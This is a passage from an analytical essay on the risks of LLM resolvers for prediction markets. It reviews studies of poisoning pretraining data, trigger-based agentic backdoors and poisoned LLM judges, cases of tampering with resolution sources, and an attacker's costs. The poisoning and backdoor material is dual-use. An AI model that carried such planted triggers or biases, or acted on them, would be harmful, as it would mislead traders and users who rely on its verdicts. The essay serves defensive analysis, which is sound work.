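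Combining this probability with the figure of 250 also assumes that a short comment affects a model as much as one of Souly's documents. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. Neither team tested whether 250 comments would be enough, and I expect the number needed to be higher.

Some developers have an LLM rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, the gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of documents and the trigger phrase of another attack in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting removes almost all of the kind of poison that works with 250 documents. The ordinary-looking claims that get through probably need far more copies to have an effect.

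Planted text that does get through could affect several developers' models. Common Crawl, a web archive, supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all the documents in two other public training sets, DCLM and FineWeb. A market that uses a panel of models to protect against a planted bias should therefore check whether the models' developers relied on the same archive, as far as they disclose it.

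### What survives post-training

Graf and colleagues then tested whether such comments change a model's preferences. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included claims favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model preferred a new statement favouring the attacker's choice over the same statement with the names swapped. They repeated the measurement after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, on clean data. The table shows how much poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens changed this rate relative to an unpoisoned model.

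| Model size | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

At this heavy dose, instruction tuning left under 15% of the effect in the two largest models, which is encouraging for anyone relying on a larger model, but the percentages differ at other doses. At a hundredth of the dose, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2 points after pretraining, and 2.3 points, or about 21%, remained after instruction tuning. That model kept a bias of 2 to 3 points at every dose. The test used three pairs of companies, so some of the variation may be noise.

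Even the smallest dose, 0.001% of the training data, takes far more than 250 documents. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so this dose is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to produce a bias of 2.3 points.

Post-training doesn't always weaken the effects of poisoned pretraining data. The belief attack by Zhang and colleagues left a consistent bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters even after more extensive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) that the effect of poisoning on triggered behaviour grew with model size. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out computer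 commands. The poisoning was meant to make an agent run a malicious command when it encountered a trigger.

When the trigger was a company's name in an ordinary file path, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% with the 1.7-billion model and 92.7% with the 4-billion model. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

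A prompt counts as a success in these rates if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries, but a resolver may run only once. Given a 92.7% success rate over 32 tries, the average rate for a single run must be between about 8% and 92.7%. It would be about 8% if every prompt had the same chance of success on each try, and 92.7% if the agent always ran the command on some prompts and never on others. For the rare string, the same calculation gives a range of 0.3% to 10.5%.

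The attack was also much weaker with less poison. With the rare string and the largest model, cutting the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.01% reduced success from 20.0% to 0.8% of prompts in a single training run. At 0.0005% (2,500 documents), the success rate was 1.4%. The constant count of 250 documents therefore doesn't seem to carry over to more complicated behaviour, at least not at a useful success rate.

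The opposite trends may arise because instruction tuning trains a model extensively on answering questions and comparing options, which may dilute a planted preference, but never shows it the trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining rare associations. The studies also used different models and post-training methods, so they don't establish that triggers outlast planted beliefs.

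The ordinary trigger is the more worrying one for a prediction market. An attacker could use the name of a company or town that is certain to appear in the market's question, and so wouldn't need to get a page into the search results. The planted command was a fixed piece of text, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that can't be reduced to fixed text would last as well. The answer "Yes" is a very short fixed text, so the finding might apply to a resolver. But a resolver normally reasons through its documents before answering, and the agents in this experiment weren't weighing evidence.

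### Why a spot check can mislead

A cautious trader might download the committed model and ask it about the contract's subject. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), Tian and Rizoiu tested how well such answers predict a model's decisions. They continued training eight open models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per fact. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on true statements.

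The models then played a game in which they answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picked the city, out of eight, that best fitted the answers. When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of tests. In the game, their answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of the truthfully trained copies. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the false capital in 99.4% of direct tests, but the rule picked it in only 2.8% of games, compared with 1.1% for the truthfully trained copy.

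The game's design explains part of this gap. The rule corrects any single wrong answer, so a false belief must affect several answers to change the choice. But the gap already appeared in the individual answers. On single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for clean models.

A model can also pass the direct test and still decide wrongly. With half as many false statements, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital for some of the poisoned facts. Those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 with the next smallest. On those facts, the training had moved the models most of the way towards the false answer without reversing their preference. Some of the accuracy lost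 to poisoning did not go to the false capital. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, while the false capital gained only 10.3.

A spot check may therefore mislead traders in either direction, by failing a model that would still decide correctly or passing one that wouldn't. Correcting the fact didn't reliably solve the problem. In one experiment, further training on true statements made the poisoned models prefer the right capital again in 96.4–100% of comparisons. But in the game they were right 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while clean models given the same correction were right 88.4% of the time. That experiment had only three runs, and the drop in accuracy was much smaller when the original poisoning had added false statements alongside true ones instead of replacing them.

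Tian and Rizoiu found the same kind of gap with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on the false posts, a Qwen model claimed in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight.

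They also asked how many people were charged and applied thresholds of 50 and 100 to each answer, much as a market contract would. As training continued, the answer "183" fell from 22 of 48 replies to three, but wrong threshold decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 because the model gave other numbers that were also too high. Models with neutral training got 68 of 96 wrong, so the false posts explain only part of the error.

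Testing the decision itself is a better check. A tester could run the complete resolver on a few hundred invented contracts, swap the names of the companies or towns, and see whether the verdicts change. That could reveal a standing bias if the tester thought of the right subject, but it would probably miss bias that appears only with a trigger. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of runs without the trigger.

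### Models trained to judge

A resolver is an LLM used as a judge, and researchers have poisoned such judges in experiments. *BadJudge* (2025), by Tong, Wang and colleagues, was the first formal study of planted triggers in LLM judges, according to the review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B to grade other models' answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned some of the training examples so that the judge would give high grades to answers containing a trigger. Poisoning 1% of the examples with a one-token trigger tripled the attacker's score. An attacker with full control over which examples to poison and how to grade them raised its score from 1.5 to 4.9.

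This is closer than gibberish to a verdict chosen by the attacker, since the judge still appears to do its job while favouring one side. The study also attacked other models that markets may depend on. With 10% of its training examples poisoned, a model that ranks documents for retrieval put the attacker's document first about 97% of the time. A resolver that uses such a ranking model has a second set of weights to commit to and protect from poisoning.

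But the attacker had much better access than an outsider would. Poisoning 1% of a specialised set of graded examples is very different from poisoning 1% of the web, and a developer can inspect the smaller set. Tong and colleagues also simulated an attacker who can only post on the web. This attacker could add triggers to examples that already had top grades but couldn't change any grades, and the score rose by 20%. Even this simulation put the text directly into the judge's fine-tuning data, skipping the collection and filtering that Graf's team estimated would let through only about one posted comment in 25.

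*AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes an experiment that likewise trained a model that reviews scientific papers to recommend a "strong accept" when its input contained a trigger, by poisoning 10–50% of its training examples. These results matter most for a platform that trains its own resolver on past disputes, especially if traders or token holders supply the examples. Such a platform could try an inexpensive defence, averaging the weights of separately trained judges. Tong and colleagues found that this cut the attack success rate to near zero without making the judge less accurate.

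### Honest documents against a planted belief

A resolver with retrieval draws on the documents it retrieves, which may contradict a belief planted in training. None of the belief tests described here reproduces that conflict. Graf's team compared the likelihood of statements, Tian and Rizoiu's models answered from memory, and Churina's team measured preferences between a true and a false answer. Any prediction about whether accurate sources would override the planted belief is therefore partly a guess.

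Clear evidence in the documents would probably outweigh a planted bias. Suppose the documents alone would lead the model to put the probability of approval at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and a planted bias cuts those odds to a third. The probability falls to 86%, and the market still settles as "yes". If the documents support approval at only 60%, the same bias lowers the probability to 33% and reverses the verdict. Real models may not combine beliefs and evidence this neatly, but a moderate bias should matter most in the ambiguous cases that traders already dispute.

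How easily a source can correct a planted belief also depends on what the belief is about. A model trained in 2026 has no record of a vote in June 2027, so it has little reason to reject the minutes that report the result. It may well have learned a position on whether conditional approvals are binding, which the minutes might not address. A bias about which sources to trust could be even harder to correct. If planted text has trained the model to treat the local newspaper's stories as invented, an accurate report in that newspaper will do little to change its verdict.

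A model's expectations can lead it to reject accurate evidence even when nobody has poisoned its training data. In the SearchGEO experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected genuine search results about OpenClaw. Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite weakness and often accepted invented products. A model that defers to its documents should be harder to manipulate through its training data but easier to fool with a forged page. Whoever chooses a resolver may therefore have to accept more exposure to one of Hall's two attacks to reduce exposure to the other, unless the model is good at judging which documents to trust.

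The evidence also comes from models far smaller than the ones a market would probably use. The largest model that any of these teams pretrained on poisoned data had 13 billion parameters, while Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion. Tian and Rizoiu tested a 48-billion-parameter model, but it received its false statements after pretraining and uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. Leading developers also do much more post-training than these experiments included. The additional training might remove a planted preference entirely, as the trend in Graf's results suggests, or leave a trigger intact, as the trend in Hu's suggests. There is no measured attack success rate for a poisoned model of the size a market would probably use when it is given the market's rules and a set of honest documents.

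## Recorded cases of interference with resolution

People have already tried to manipulate the sources that real prediction markets settle on, and some seem to have made money from it. None of these markets used an LLM resolver, but a model would have relied on the same map, article or temperature reading, so each case gives some idea of how one would have performed.

### A road intersection in Myrnohrad

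On Polymarket, traders could bet on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by November 15, 2025. Under the rules, which the trading-data site Struct reproduces, "Yes" won if the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, had shaded any part of a specific road intersection red on its online map by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time that day. "Yes" would still win if Russia later lost the intersection. Struct reports $289,000 in trading among 576 traders. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* gives $1.3 million, possibly because it also counts contracts with other deadlines.

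The map turned red although there was no sign of a Russian advance there, and Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town weeks later. A few traders who had bet on this unlikely outcome stood to make as much as 33,000%, a return that requires buying $1 contracts for about 0.3 cents each. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirmed on November 17 that somebody had made an unauthorised edit on the night of November 15–16, and that the edit was gone before the next day's work began. By then Polymarket had paid the winners, according to Responsible Statecraft. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) also reports that the market resolved in their favour.

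Meduza (2025) mentions a Polymarket user who publicly accused the institute of falsifying its maps some weeks before the press reported the story.

Less is known about who made the edit and why. The institute took a researcher's name off its website on November 18, and one unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that it had fired him, but the institute has not confirmed this. None of these reports shows that he held contracts or took money from anyone who did. The timing is also in doubt. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the change just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, early morning in Washington and well before the night the institute named. Some traders also suspect an ISW map from October 29, which showed Russia holding a railway in Kupiansk when two rival maps did not. That is only an allegation. Front lines are hard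 to place, and according to Responsible Statecraft, many Polymarket gamblers assume a market was rigged when they lose.

An LLM that had to go by the ISW map would probably have made the same mistake. The rules excluded temporary glitches and errors, but nobody could tell that night from the shading alone that it was an error. The rules also named a second map, DeepStateMap, but only for use if the first was unavailable. A resolver free to compare the two maps and search for reports of a Russian advance would have had good reason to hesitate. Text-based retrieval like Kota's might have missed the shading, and the verdict would then have depended on what people had written about the map.

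Waiting a day would have been a simpler protection. The institute now posts a note on the map while staff are editing it and another when the day's version is final, so a contract could require the final version.

A named source can also be wrong without an attacker. In the contract on the end of the US government shutdown, the official website changed a day late, so traders who had picked the right date lost their bets. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter version of Hall's essay, notes that the reasons for the delay are still unclear. An LLM required to rely on the website would have settled the market the same way, while one asked when the shutdown ended would have found plenty of news reports about the signing of the bill. The traders would have lost just as much if someone had paid the site's administrator to delay the update. Interference of this kind is hard to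 prove because an outsider would have trouble distinguishing it from an innocent delay.

### A reporter who refused to change his story

In March 2026, gamblers tried to get a journalist to rewrite an accurate report. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) is a first-person account by the journalist, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel. On March 10, he had reported on the paper's live blog that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh, outside Jerusalem, and hurt nobody. He didn't know that traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the market's rules, a missile that Israel had intercepted didn't count, even if the debris caused damage, so anyone holding "no" contracts needed the explosion to have come from falling debris.

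The first emails were fairly polite, claiming that local authorities had corrected their own reports and asking him to do the same. He replied that the army had described a warhead, and that the footage showed an explosion far too large for a fragment. Someone then circulated a forged screenshot of an email in which he appeared to confirm the interception and promise a correction. A journalist at another outlet also asked him to change the report on behalf of an acquaintance, who turned out to have money on the market and had offered the journalist a share of the winnings.

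On the night of March 14–15 the messages turned into threats. A man calling himself Haim said Fabian would cost him and others $900,000, that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him, and that they had found out where Fabian lived and who his siblings were. Haim also offered Fabian money. Fabian went to the police and did not change the report.

There is good evidence that the threats were real. The Washington Post reviewed one of the messages for a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved. However, the $900,000 figure comes from the sender, and neither Fabian nor the Post identifies the people behind the names. Fabian published his account while the demands were still arriving, so it doesn't cover how the market settled.

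Because the attempt failed, an LLM reading the article would have found accurate information. If Fabian had given in, it would have found a false correction in a real newspaper, written by a reporter who covers the army. Readers are expected to disregard the version a correction replaces, so other outlets' copies of the original report might also have lost their value as evidence. In one of the emails, the sender complained that the Economic Times, an Indian business site, was already quoting Fabian, so the gamblers evidently understood that other outlets were relying on his report.

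Only the forged screenshot in the campaign could have misled a model without anyone's cooperation. A resolver that searched social media might have found what looked like the reporter's own admission. A careful model should give the screenshot little weight while the original article is still online unchanged, but a less careful one might decline to answer because of it.

### Two warm evenings in Paris

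Polymarket takes bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris, and until April 2026 it settled them with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of April 6, the temperature there suddenly rose about 4°C. On April 15 it reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C and then jumped to 21.9°C within 12 minutes, while the humidity fell sharply. *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, in The Straits Times, reports these figures and says both spikes set the day's high. The two contracts together attracted about $1.4 million, and each drew more than twice the usual volume.

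*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winning bets of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second. According to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), the account that won on April 6 was only a few days old, and a trader who bought shortly before the second spike made 180 times the stake. The Straits Times found that someone made over $21,000 on April 15 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's high. If that was the same trader, the stake was about $120.

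Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged the first spike the same evening. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport, also reported the odd data. No neighbouring station had recorded anything similar. The national forecasting agency, Météo-France, examined the data, inspected the station and filed a police complaint alleging that someone had tampered with an automated data system. Investigators have not confirmed a cause. Many headlines mentioned a battery-powered hairdryer, an idea that began as speculation on Infoclimat's forum.

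The body that owns the sensor has formally alleged tampering, and the circumstantial evidence is strong, but nobody has proved it. Polymarket did not reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea, and on April 19 it switched to a station at Le Bourget airport without announcing the change. People had spotted the first spike within hours, yet the same sensor decided another contract nine days later. Detecting an attack quickly does little for the losing traders unless someone has the authority to stop the payment and is willing to use it.

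An LLM that received only the airport's daily maximum would have accepted it. With the minute-by-minute data and readings from nearby stations, even a weak model could have detected a problem, because the temperature doesn't normally rise 5°C in 12 minutes on a cooling evening. But detecting the problem doesn't determine how the market should resolve, because the contract was based on the highest temperature the station recorded, and the station did record the false reading. Whoever writes the rules has to decide beforehand whether a false reading counts.

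The move to Le Bourget replaced one sensor with another. Using the median of three stations, which software can calculate without an LLM, would force an attacker to tamper with two to change the result much. If the true highs were 18.5°C, 18.8°C and 19.1°C, heating the first sensor to 22°C would raise the median only from 18.8°C to 19.1°C.

### Invented polls in real newspapers

In August 2026, a fake polling firm called Median Strategies published made-up polls of the Los Angeles mayor's race and of elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. Several news organisations reported the Los Angeles results as genuine, and the mayor, Karen Bass, promoted them before the Los Angeles Times exposed the hoax.

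The evidence so far suggests that the fake polls were not meant to manipulate prediction markets, though many people suspected they were. Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that the 21-year-old behind the polls called them a social experiment and denied betting on the races. Kalshi looked through his account and found no such bets, according to two people with knowledge of his trades. Polymarket was still checking its overseas platform, where people can trade anonymously.

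A false poll would not have misled a resolver that read the official election count, but it could decide a contract about the polls themselves, such as whether a candidate will lead in any new survey by the end of the month. An LLM that found the same figures in several established outlets would have had good reason to accept them. Yet all of those articles would have relied on one invented firm, just as the copied reports of the tram vote relied on a single source.

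Hall expected planting stories to be expensive at major outlets and feasible at smaller ones. One young man with a made-up company got his poll numbers into several outlets. He may have been lucky in his choice of subject, since newsrooms want fresh polls before an election and can't easily check how a pollster got its results. A false report of a council vote would be easier to check with a phone call.

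### Token holders with money on the outcome

When humans settle a market by vote, someone can manipulate the vote without corrupting a source. The best-known complaint about UMA's token votes concerns a March 2025 Polymarket contract, with about $7 million traded, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. The two governments had not signed a deal, but the token holders settled the market as "yes". Traders accused one large holder of casting about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification of the rules but refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure. An LLM given that week's news would probably have answered "no", though officials' statements that a deal was close might have led it to the wrong answer.

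The Wall Street Journal compared UMA votes with Polymarket trading over a year and linked at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

These figures establish a conflict of interest, but they do not show that any result was wrong. A link to Polymarket is unsurprising among people who spend their time settling its disputes, and a voter with a stake may have held too few tokens to affect the outcome or may have bet on the correct side. However, the analysis could count only the accounts it could link, and voters could hide bets by using separate wallets. The true share of compromised votes could be lower or higher than one in five.

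UMA rejects the accusation. James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees it, told the paper that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money. Some complaints fit that description. One trader in the article lost $567 on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the tokens went to the view that the truce covered Hezbollah. The question was ambiguous, and an LLM might well have agreed with the majority.

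In April, UMA.rocks, a service that votes on behalf of holders who pool their tokens, removed a committee member over alleged market manipulation. He denied any manipulation but acknowledged that he regularly bet on disputes while taking part in the vote on them. He argued that voters with no money at stake spend five minutes at most on a question, while traders do the research. Traders may do the research, but one who finds that his own bet is wrong has a reason not to say so.

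Judges with conflicts of interest also exist outside cryptocurrency. In the a16z crypto newsletter, Hall gives the example of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. Committees of major market participants decide whether a default has occurred, and critics have raised similar complaints about secrecy and self-interest.

Polymarket can also affect an outcome by clarifying a question's rules. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by market creators among about 185,000 questions. Of the clarifications he could match to a particular request for an answer, about 83% came after the request was made but before anyone had proposed an answer. Most were presumably honest attempts to prevent a dispute. A committed prompt would protect traders from self-serving clarifications by removing this discretion, but it would also leave badly worded questions uncorrected.

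Hall's case for an LLM is strong where voters have money at stake, since a model with fixed weights has no bet on the outcome. In the map and sensor cases, however, replacing UMA's voters with an LLM would not correct the false information that both would start from.

### Chatbots that read planted pages

More evidence comes from attempts, under way for some time, to influence the text that deployed chatbots use. The largest suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human visitors, so some researchers suspect that they are mainly meant to get this material into the text collected for AI models.

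In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), by Alyukov and colleagues, found that four chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, sometimes to debunk them. The researchers concluded that the references mostly reflected data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets had published so little that the search had nothing better to return.

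Much of the gap probably comes from how the audits chose and worded their questions. NewsGuard started from claims it knew the network had pushed and asked the chatbots about each one in three ways, one of which imitated a user who wanted help spreading the falsehood. A chatbot that writes the requested propaganda has failed a safety test, but it may still answer correctly when asked whether the claim is true, which is the task a resolver faces. The audits also differed in their chatbots, dates and scoring rules. Neither percentage measures how often chatbots accept Russian propaganda as true in general, and neither comes from a test in which a model had to apply a market's rules. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI companies, so it has some commercial interest in the problem being large.

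The audits are even less informative about how the claims reached the chatbots' answers. If a chatbot links to a Pravda page, it evidently retrieved that page, but it may also have absorbed the claim in training. If it repeats the claim without a link, the cause could be training, an uncited search result or another site that copied the story. An auditor who can only type questions into a commercial product can't tell which explanation is right. With an open model, an auditor can fairly easily ask each question with search off and then on, using the same weights. Claims that appear only with search on came from retrieval, while those that appear with it off came from training or from the wording of the question. Distinguishing between those two causes would require a control model trained without the network's pages.

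The difference matters because Hall's two routes need different defences. A market operator can exclude suspect websites from the search on the day of settlement, but can't remove their text from a model that has already learned it.

If data voids are the main cause, contracts on obscure subjects like the Marlow Bay tram are the most vulnerable, because the attacker may have written the first page on the subject.

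In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Germain had to get his page through a live search, a step that SearchGEO assumed. He also chose a question with no competing answers, so his test provides little evidence about whether a page would work if it had to contradict the council's minutes and a local newspaper.

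### Attempts that nobody hears about

LLM resolvers are too new to have much of a record. Delphi opened in April 2026, and Prophet's trial in May used $10,000 of the company's own money. Someone who can manipulate a $14 million market by other means has little reason to attack either. Even a record free of interference on these platforms would therefore be weak evidence that the design resists attack.

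The older markets have a longer record, but the cases that became public are an unrepresentative sample. People noticed the Paris spikes because hobbyists and an insurance specialist watch that station, and they noticed the Myrnohrad edit because it contradicted extensive reporting on the war. An altered page on a small council's website might have no regular readers except the people who bet on it, and the losing traders would need an earlier copy to prove the change. A reporter who accepts money to change a sentence has no reason to tell anyone, and Fabian worries that other journalists might take such an offer.

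Failed attempts are even easier to miss. If a forged page never reaches the search results, or the resolver ignores it, the attacker loses a small bet and nobody else learns of the attack. Threats are an exception, because the person who receives them can disclose them publicly.

We can't calculate a success rate from these cases because the record doesn't show what share of successes or failures becomes public. If we count the map and the sensor as successes and the pressure on Fabian as a failure, the rate is 67%. But if the public hears about half of all successes and only 5% of failures, there were really four successes and 20 failures, and the rate is 17%. If the public hears about 10% of successes and half of failures, there were 20 successes and two failures, and the rate is 91%.

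False alarms inflate the record. Thousands of markets settle every week, so some long shots will come in by chance shortly after a suspicious purchase, and the people who lost will look for someone to blame. Investigators got further in Paris than in Kupiansk because they had minute-by-minute readings and other stations to compare them with. An LLM resolver that kept a copy of every document it read and recorded when it read it would give investigators similar evidence, but someone would still have to check it before the money was paid out.

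## What each attack costs and when it pays

An attacker who can get a forged page past a resolver still has to decide whether a particular market is worth the trouble. That depends on four amounts:

expected profit = q × V − S − C

The attacker stakes S on contracts and spends C on the attack. The contracts pay V if the false verdict stands, which has probability q, and nothing otherwise, so the attacker breaks even on average when q equals (S + C) / V.

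C depends partly on how effective the attacker wants the attack to be. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (2026), which studies software that reads prices from automated trading pools, defines the cost of manipulation as the smallest loss an attacker must accept to move the reported price by a given factor. For a yes/no verdict, the equivalent would be the least an attacker must spend to reverse it with a given probability. None of the experiments on false pages or poisoned training data measured that, so the dollar amounts in the examples below are invented.

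### How market depth limits the payout

An attacker can win only as much as other traders are willing to bet on the other side. Suppose the Marlow Bay council has rejected the tram line, and traders are offering 50,000 "yes" contracts at each of 5, 8, 12, 15 and 30 cents. The first 200,000 cost $20,000 and would pay $200,000 if the attack succeeds. The last 50,000 cost $15,000, but with a 25% chance of success they are worth only $12,500 to the attacker. However large the market is, the attacker has no reason to keep buying once the price exceeds the chance of success.

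The price also depends on when the attacker buys. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) points out that once an outcome is clear, contracts on the losing side may trade near zero. The winning traders in the Myrnohrad market apparently paid about 0.3 cents. At that price, 200,000 contracts cost $600, and an attack costing $15,000 breaks even at a 7.8% chance of success.

Headlines about market size usually overstate what an attacker could win, because trading volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the possible gain from open interest, the value of the positions still open. This estimate is usually still too high, because one attacker rarely holds a whole side of the market. Nechepurenko likewise warns against equating open interest with one participant's gain from manipulation.

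The best measurement of actual profits comes from a market that software settles without an LLM. Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract pays $1 if the price is higher at the end than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that after the contract launched in February 2026, large orders began arriving on Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in the ten seconds before each close. Part of the resulting price movement reversed within another ten seconds.

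They classified about 1,600 five-minute periods with unusually heavy late trading as manipulated. When the late orders in these periods went against a side the market had just given a 90–100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. A group of 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods over two months. That is only about $5,100 per period, because the median period had about 105,000 contracts, but the attackers could repeat the trade many times a day.

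Dai and colleagues identified the accounts by their profits and did not see who placed the orders on Binance, so some accounts may belong to traders who were just quick or lucky. The total presumably also omits the attackers' losses on Binance. Still, the findings are good evidence that people will corrupt a source repeatedly for modest sums if the attack is cheap.

### How the two attacks differ

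| | Source corruption | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Hours to weeks before settlement | Months or years before the market opens |
| Outlay | Again for each market | Mostly once, before any market exists |
| Private testing | Possible before staking, except for whether the search will return the page | Possible before staking, but only after paying to plant the text |
| Detection | The page is public while traders are watching the question | The text is old and scattered, but repeated wins may expose the attacker |
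| Reuse | Limited, unless the attacker controls a source that many markets use | Possible in every market that the same model settles |

If a forged page appears a few hours after someone buys long-shot contracts, an investigator would ask whether the buyer forged it. Planted comments might be two years older than the trade, which would make them hard to connect to it. The attacker still has to collect the winnings, though, and a single account that keeps winning after strange verdicts would attract attention.

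An attacker can sometimes reuse a corrupted source too. Readings from the temperature sensor in Paris settled two suspicious markets nine days apart. A corrupt reporter or someone with a website login could help an attacker more than once, but a forged story about one council vote won't help with the next market.

### A worked example

Every price and probability in this example is invented, including those in the variations. Only the number of poisoning attempts comes from research.

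The attacker pays $20,000 for contracts that will pay $200,000 if the false verdict stands. Corrupting the sources costs $15,000 and works 25% of the time, so the expected profit is

0.25 × $200,000 − $20,000 − $15,000 = $15,000

The attack breaks even at $35,000 / $200,000, or 17.5%. The attacker loses the whole $35,000 three times out of four.

Rehearsing the attack raises its expected profit. Suppose the 25% is a 50% chance that the model accepts the page multiplied by a 50% chance that the search returns it. The attacker spends $3,000 of the $15,000 on drafts, tries them on a private copy of the model, and gives up if none works. Half the time, the attacker gives up and loses only $3,000. The other half, the attacker goes ahead with a 50% chance of success and an expected profit of $65,000. The average profit rises from $15,000 to $31,000, even though the forged page is no more persuasive.

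For poisoning, the attacker tries to post text on 190,000 pages at 5 cents each, which costs $9,500. The number comes from combining Graf and colleagues' inclusion probability with the 250-document result. Four things then have to happen:

- The poison enters the model's training and has an effect (0.5).
- The market's creator chooses that model (0.2).
- The market's question suits the poison (0.3).
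- The poison decides the verdict (0.05).

Multiplying these gives 0.0015, or 0.15%. The attacker tests the fixed model first and stakes $20,000 only if the poison works, in which case the attack earns $180,000. The expected gain from one market is therefore 0.0015 × $180,000 = $270. The attacker would need about 36 markets to recover the $9,500, and would expect to lose $9,230 with only one.

The assumption of a perfect test favors the attacker, who can't actually run the resolver on the final documents until they exist. By then, contracts on the false side may be harder to buy.

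### When the ranking changes

| Variation | Source corruption: expected profit per market | Poisoning: markets needed to recover the outlay |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $15,000 | 36 |
| Stake and payout a tenth as large | −$12,000 | 352 |
| Forged page works 15% of the time | −$5,000 | 36 |
| Every creator chooses the poisoned model | $15,000 | 8 |
| Poison decides 0.5% of suitable markets | $15,000 | 352 |
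| Poisoning takes 8 million attempts | $15,000 | 1,482 |

The last row may be the most realistic, since training on 250 poisoned documents only made models produce gibberish. At 5 cents an attempt, leaving even a small bias in Graf and colleagues' largest model would cost $400,000. That result also depended on text with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which filters can easily spot. Without the labels, even the highest dose left no bias towards the attacker's choice in that model after instruction tuning.

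Forging evidence costs $15,000 regardless of the market's size, so at these prices it is profitable only if the payout exceeds $100,000. Poisoning has no comparable cost per market, so it can in principle make money from thousands of markets too small to justify a forgery. If each market pays out $20,000, it adds an expected $27, or $135,000 across 5,000 markets.

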